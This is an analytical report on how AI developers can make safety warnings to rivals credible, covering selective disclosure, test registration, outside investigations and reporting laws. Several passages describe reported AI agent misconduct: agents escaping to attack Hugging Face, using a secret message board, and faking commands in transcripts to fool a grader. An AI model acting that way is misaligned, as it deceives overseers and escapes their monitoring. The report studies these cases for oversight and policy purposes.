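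Other apparent sacrifices are less convincing. On the day he endorsed Amodei's essay, Altman called a stock market listing in 2026 "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety. But OpenAI's finance chief had told employees the previous month that a listing could come as early as 2027, so the company may have given up little by ruling out 2026.

Some warnings came from people whose employers did not stand to gain from them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. These statements reveal what some insiders believe, but they contain no test results that a rival could check.

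Google's silence is also difficult to explain if news of a breach attracts customers. Google could have reported an incident much like the ones its rivals had already disclosed, and in its case the model stopped by itself. Instead, it waited until a newspaper reported the breaches. Meta, too, emphasized how limited its case was.

The charge that a warning is marketing is strongest when only the developer can check the claim and the claim makes its product sound impressive, as with the first announcement of what Mythos could do. It is weakest against a breach that the victim confirms. Amodei's policy proposals need separate scrutiny, because the Hugging Face attack can be good evidence of danger without showing that developers need an antitrust waiver.

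The critics also have financial interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies racing to build AI, and Cohere competes with the laboratories that Gomez accused. Anyone who dismisses the laboratories' warnings because of a financial motive would have to dismiss the critics' reassurances for the same reason.

### Earlier cases of selective disclosure

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it was sometimes deceptive or aggressive and even threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on them. The behavior was public, but Microsoft did not disclose the technical and institutional choices that led to it, which other developers would have needed to know to avoid the same failure. Casper and colleagues think Microsoft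 kept quiet because a report would not have helped its public relations.

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, distinguish four ways in which companies can distort evidence about risk, based on the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals:

- They can influence what research takes place and how, for example by not running a test that might produce an alarm.
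- They can control who sees the information, both inside and outside the company.
- They can shape how far people trust the evidence, for example by casting doubt on whoever produced it.
- They can avoid or limit their recognition of a risk.

Several events of 2026 resemble items on this list. OpenAI influenced what outsiders would study by limiting their review to one week. Google controlled who saw the information by keeping its breaches private, and arguably limited its recognition of the risk by ruling out misalignment. None of this proves bad faith, since a company may restrict a review so that it finishes quickly, and Google may be right about its model. The list is more useful for identifying what a rival should ask about than for establishing a motive.

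The clearest documented case of a developer picking its best results from a large pool involves favorable evidence, not warnings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by people's votes on their answers. It found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

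If the 27 versions Meta tested privately had been equally good, and their scores had differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would have been about two standard deviations above the average. The leaderboard did not show how many versions had been tested, so readers could not allow for this. The real differences between versions may have been larger than the noise, in which case private testing also helped Meta find a better model.

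This case makes it more plausible that a developer would selectively disclose alarms if it wanted to frighten a rival, since the method is the same. But few companies want to publicize evidence that their product is dangerous, while almost all want it to look good. The disclosures of 2026 include no documented case of a developer hand-picking alarms to exaggerate a danger. The documented problems are delay, missing detail and descriptions that made a breach sound less serious.

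### Warnings and beliefs that remain hidden

The known incidents are a selected sample of all incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Without the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts when it did, and Irregular might not have reviewed its tests. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar records remain unread, or how many warnings developers have read and kept private. A developer may also have warned a competitor privately. If the competitor acted on the warning without saying why, outsiders would see only a delayed release or an unexplained change in testing.

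It is equally hard to tell from the public record whether a warning changed a rival's beliefs. Altman and Musk had both called for a slower pace before Amodei published his essay, and Hassabis had his own proposal to promote. A rival may also endorse a warning to avoid looking reckless, or stay silent while taking it seriously.

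## Ways to keep shared warnings credible, and how well they work

Developer A can make its warning easier to believe by letting others check it, or by accepting rules that limit what it can leave out. None of these safeguards removes every reason for doubt, and the ones that reveal the most to its rival, B, also require A to give up the most.

### Letting the rival repeat the test

If A picked its alarm from ten tests, B's estimate of the danger rises from 10% to only 15%, below its 30% action threshold. B can make up for A's selection by running the test itself. A has no say in that result, so B does not have to discount it. Suppose both companies use the same training method, so that their models are either both dangerous or both safe. If B runs the test once and gets an alarm, its odds of danger rise by a further factor of 5, which brings its estimate to about 46%. If B gets no alarm,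 its estimate falls to about 9%.

B's own alarm alone would have brought it to 36%. But A's selected alarm, though worthless to B by itself, is useful when combined with B's test, because about a third of safe systems get through A's ten tests without an alarm. Over 1,000 systems, B would gain about 1,740 units if it paused only when A had an alarm to show and its own test also raised one, compared with 800 if it relied on its own test alone.

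To check a warning from its rival A, developer B needs to run a new test, because replaying A's logs would only confirm that A did not invent the alarm. B does better to write its own version of the test, since reusing one with a flaw that makes every model look dangerous would repeat A's mistake. B also has a motive to find nothing, because an alarm would oblige it to pause. Finally, B needs a model similar enough to A's to show the same fault, so warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify them.

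A could instead let B test A's model. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, in what OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. Each company relaxed some of its filters so that the tests could run. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An agent built on Anthropic's model Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the tested models. Claude also graded the conversations, with the tested model's identity hidden in nearly all cases.

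When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, both reported results that reflected badly on their own. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, and refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. A company that only wanted to slow its competitor would have had little reason to praise the competitor's models, so the praise makes the criticism easier to believe. However, each company knew the other would publish findings about it, and they exchanged results before publication,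 which may have made both more polite.

The exercise was better at finding faults than at measuring them. Anthropic's testers could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and gave those models software tools in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the format in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic had also built some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

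A more serious limitation is that the tests covered only models already on the market. A private warning usually concerns a model that nobody outside the company can use, such as the prototype that helped attack Hugging Face. A would be reluctant to give B access to such a model, and probably shouldn't if it is dangerous.

Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organizing. They think companies can reach more testers by publishing the tests. But a developer can then train its models to pass them. Amin Karbasi, a scientist at Cisco, suggests in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that this could be happening if every model scores 95%.

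### Registering tests in advance

Registration aims to prevent A's selection, rather than get round it as repeating a test does. Before running any tests, A lists them all where it cannot later change the list, and afterwards it reports every result. B then knows how many tests A ran, as well as how many raised an alarm. In the base case, B would pause if at least four of A's ten registered tests raised an alarm. The table compares this rule with the alternatives for 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, leaving out the cost of the tests.

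| What B relies on | Dangerous systems B pauses for | Safe systems B pauses for | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm that A picked from ten tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One test of B's own | 50 | 90 | 800 |
| A's selected alarm and one test of B's own | 50 | 59 | 1,740 |
| All the results of A's ten registered tests | 83 | 12 | 5,450 |

Medicine has good evidence of what happens when companies can choose which results to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies register trials with the FDA if they plan to use them in an application for approval, so its files include trials that never reached a journal. Of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, the FDA judged 38 positive, and all but one of those were published. It judged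 the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative.

A doctor who read all the published trials would have thought 94% were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger than in the FDA's data. A positive trial had a 97% chance of being published as a success, and any other trial had a 31% chance, so a published success had a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The FDA had the full record, but that did not help doctors who saw only the journals. A register of AI tests would likewise help B only if somebody compared it with what A disclosed.

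*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined how the results of 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute changed when public registration became standard. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance, so they cannot switch to a more flattering one afterwards.

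This is a comparison over time rather than an experiment, and other things changed too. Ordinary care may have improved, for example, leaving new treatments less room to do better. Kaplan and Irvin found that changes in industry funding or in the use of placebos did not explain the fall. Even if registration caused only half of the fall, freedom to choose among outcomes would account for more than 40% of the earlier successes.

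Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in clinical trials. A clinical trial takes years and needs patients, but A can run many AI tests in an afternoon, then register and rerun only those that raised an alarm. If a test's result varies by chance each time, A gains little from rehearsing, because the registered run might not raise an alarm. If the test always gives the same result for a given model, the registered run repeats the alarm A selected, and B would put the danger at 36% when it should put it at 15%. A could address this by registering its tests before it finishes training the model, or by letting an outsider choose which tests to run.

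Developers also can't register an accident in advance. OpenAI could have registered the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and reported every score, without mentioning that its agents had escaped. A developer can instead register a search, by promising to review all its test records from a given period for a stated list of behaviors and to report how many records it reviewed. Anthropic gave such a total for its review in July, but it had not announced the search beforehand.

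*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require an inventory of safety claims. For each claim, authors would state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and what evidence a reader would need to evaluate the claim. The rule would apply to any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the result, so it would cover warnings as well as reassurances.

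The inventory would list a paper's claims but not every test run, so it would help B repeat tests more than it would help B count the discarded ones. Companies might also avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that readers can learn something about a claim if a laboratory cannot share its evidence even in confidence. This is the unraveling argument again, and it depends on readers being suspicious enough of what they don't see.

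### Giving outsiders the full record

An outsider who can read all of A's records can tell B how many tests an alarm is based on and whether A has described it fairly. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed public example. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

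On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft report that their data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by a simple search for agents that had used the secret message board. This larger set overlapped with the first and led them to expand and revise their report considerably.

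To check whether any transcripts were still missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is enough for this check, because if agents with missing transcripts had written 5% of the messages, the chance of drawing none of theirs would be less than 1%. But the copy of the board also came from OpenAI, so this method could not detect anything missing from both the transcripts and the board.

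The investigation also exposed a weakness in verifiable evidence. The AI agents tried to forge some, so an honest developer could pass on false evidence without knowing it. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they learned how to make it look as though they had run a different command. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain faked commands, although those it found were small trials and easy to spot. It found no agent that had deleted its logs afterwards, but could not rule this out.

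The transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time they had, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR reports that these copies often made mistakes and tended to uncritically adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. A rival needs that information to judge whether its own models have the same fault. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires, including running the models involved and searching their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers and read complete reasoning records, but could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had also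 blocked its own researchers from using the model.

#### Evaluators who need to be invited back

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for the broad scope and terms of the work. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its investigators knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

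METR depends on other companies besides OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* states that Anthropic and xAI have also provided access and computing credits. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He blames the same dependence for short testing periods and limited access. Some testers said they now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

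A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it if companies would not provide it voluntarily. METR's reply, in effect, is that early access on imperfect terms is better than none, and that OpenAI shared more data each time METR asked.

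An evaluator's dependence on a company makes its reassurances less credible, but not necessarily its alarms. If an evaluator suppresses the same share of true and false alarms, say half of each, a published alarm still raises B's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to 36%. A report of no alarm lowers the estimate only to about 8%, instead of the 6% it would reach if the evaluator published every alarm. The greater harm is that B never hears half of the true alarms.

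Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR had some success with companies as a group. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluators had received. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents operate without permission, but could not make them very robust. It published the report in May, two months before the attack, so a warning from an outsider with unusual access was not enough to prevent a related failure.

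#### The pledges of September 2026

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would go further because they would work inside the company. They could notice an alarm as it happened, before the company decided what to show them, and could also see tests the company never mentioned.

The published record up to early November shows more work by outsiders, but not yet a permanent presence. METR reported on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October. METR had done similar projects before the pledges, including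 an attack on Anthropic's monitoring system in March, so the recent projects do not show that either company has kept its promise. To judge that, a rival would need to know who is embedded, what they can open without asking, whether they can publish without the company's consent, and who can remove them.

### Requiring reports by law

Legislation can help when A would otherwise say nothing. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require leading developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same way. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours but does not take effect until January 2027.

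Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack under laws of this kind. Three of the four types of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. An incident of the remaining type has to meet three conditions:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring;
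- it did so outside a test designed to bring out this behavior;
- the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought that the attack might meet the first two conditions, but that the last would be the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, before METR described how the agents had faked commands in their own transcripts. That finding strengthens the case that there was deception, but a company's lawyers could still argue either way about whether the attack demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

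The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident also centers on harm, including harm to health, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with an initial report due within five days, so the Hugging Face attack fits its wording better than that of the state laws.

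Even when a law applies, B may learn little from it. Arnold and Llerena say that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, so a competitor cannot get them by asking. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to share information with companies that may have the same weakness. They also object that some state laws prevent officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

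The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and in Kartik's model a very small penalty for misreporting has little effect. The urn experiments showed that a duty to disclose does not stop selection either.

The main objection to a reporting duty is that it may discourage developers from looking for danger, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. Arnold and Llerena accept that a company might skip its risk assessments, or make them less rigorous, if assessments were the only thing that could trigger a report. They propose setting minimum standards for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymize some of their reports. They add that a voluntary system also discourages openness, because the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. In August, for example, outsiders could criticize Anthropic's breaches but not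 Google's.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether an event was surprising or revealed a safety failure, rather than on whether it had already hurt someone. This would suit warnings better, since they are most useful before harm occurs. It would also give companies more room to argue about what counts as surprising, which is one reason Arnold and Llerena want a regulator with the power to refine the rules.

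### Sharing through a common body

A developer willing to warn its rivals needs a way to reach them. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how this works are public.

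A common body has some advantages over private messages. If A has to send the same warning to every member, it cannot tell one rival that a danger is serious and another that it is minor. A false alarm would also damage A's reputation with five companies at once. But members still choose what to submit, so the agreement does not prevent selective disclosure. It also leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, and B may hesitate to pause if a company outside the group will keep going.

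There is little sign that the agreement spread the most important warnings in 2026. All four developers with breaches in Irregular's tests were members. OpenAI's agents had been improvising secret message boards since at least May, but Anthropic and Google learned of their own breaches only after the Hugging Face attack became public. OpenAI may have shared something privately that others did not act on, or it may not have understood what it was seeing.

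Antitrust law gives companies a reason to be cautious because it restricts what competitors can agree on or tell one another. Felstead identifies four areas of concern: agreements to limit output, price fixing, dividing up a market and sharing commercially sensitive information. He argues that the possibility of a case can deter cooperation on safety even if the companies would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what was permissible. That year, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in place since 2000, which left companies with less guidance.

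The legal risk depends on what A wants to do. If it sends B the logs of an escape, the main question is whether they contain commercially sensitive information. If the two companies agree to stop training, they have agreed to limit output, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead's table of possible forms of cooperation includes sharing incidents and near misses, as well as agreeing to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold.

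One proposal is to create safe harbors, which are rules that protect specified conduct from prosecution or lawsuits. Congress could model them on existing laws about sharing information and joint research. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged information about cyber threats. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages faced by research partners who notify the government of their project.

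Critics such as Gomez suspect that large companies would use legal protection for sharing warnings to run a cartel. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting only the exchange of test results, incident reports and methods for checking them, and by requiring companies to give the government a copy. Discussions of prices, customers and release dates would remain unprotected. This narrow safe harbor would allow one company to warn another but not to negotiate a joint pause, which would need separate permission and much closer supervision. If a company could share its evidence without legal risk and still kept it secret, its rivals could also draw a stronger conclusion from that choice.

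### When the proof is itself dangerous

All of these safeguards work better with more detailed evidence, but the detail may reveal secrets or help someone misuse a model. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers the same problem for government AI safety institutes. She warns that detailed testing methods could help someone bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and even leaked results could point competitors or criminals toward research they had not thought promising.

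Thurnherr sorts information by how safely the institutes could share it with their counterparts abroad. In her view, they could share incident definitions and testing standards by default, but should decide case by case about detailed test methods and results obtained after a model's release. They should share detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and test results from before a release, only with highly trusted partners. The evidence B would most need in order to check a private warning therefore falls mostly into the categories she would restrict.

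Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find similar risks when rival states cooperate. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, and joint work can expose secrets or let a partner plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They consider research on verification methods one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. They also describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI developer may likewise be able to tell a rival how to detect a fault without revealing how to build the model that has it.

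Controlled access partly solves this problem by letting a few trusted people examine the full evidence and report their conclusions to everyone else. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this for papers whose evidence is too sensitive to publish. A panel of five to seven academics and staff of government safety institutes would review the evidence in confidence and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. Anyone who had worked with the company in the previous five years would be excluded. Authors who would not show the panel their evidence could still mention a claim but could not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. The first trial would handle at most five papers a year, far too few to cover the tests that developers run.

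For B, the most valuable part of such a statement might be just the number of tests that raised an alarm. Suppose A shows B one alarm and an inspector confirms that A ran ten tests. B's estimate is then 15%. It rises to 67% if the inspector adds that four of the ten tests raised an alarm, and falls to about 0.3% if only one did. The number of alarms can therefore determine whether B pauses, and sharing it doesn't reveal how the model works.

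A can similarly protect its list of tests by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list that does not reveal its contents. If A later shows the list to an inspector, the inspector can recompute the code and confirm that A has not changed the list since publishing the hash. The hash does not prove that A registered every test it ran, so the inspector would still need to look at A's computing records.

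B then has to trust the inspector instead of A, and trust it a great deal. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A controls the inspector, and that a controlled inspector would report four alarms in ten tests whatever A had found. That report would raise B's estimate to only 22%, compared with 67% if B trusted the inspector completely. B would have to be about 95% sure of the inspector's independence for its estimate to reach its 30% threshold.
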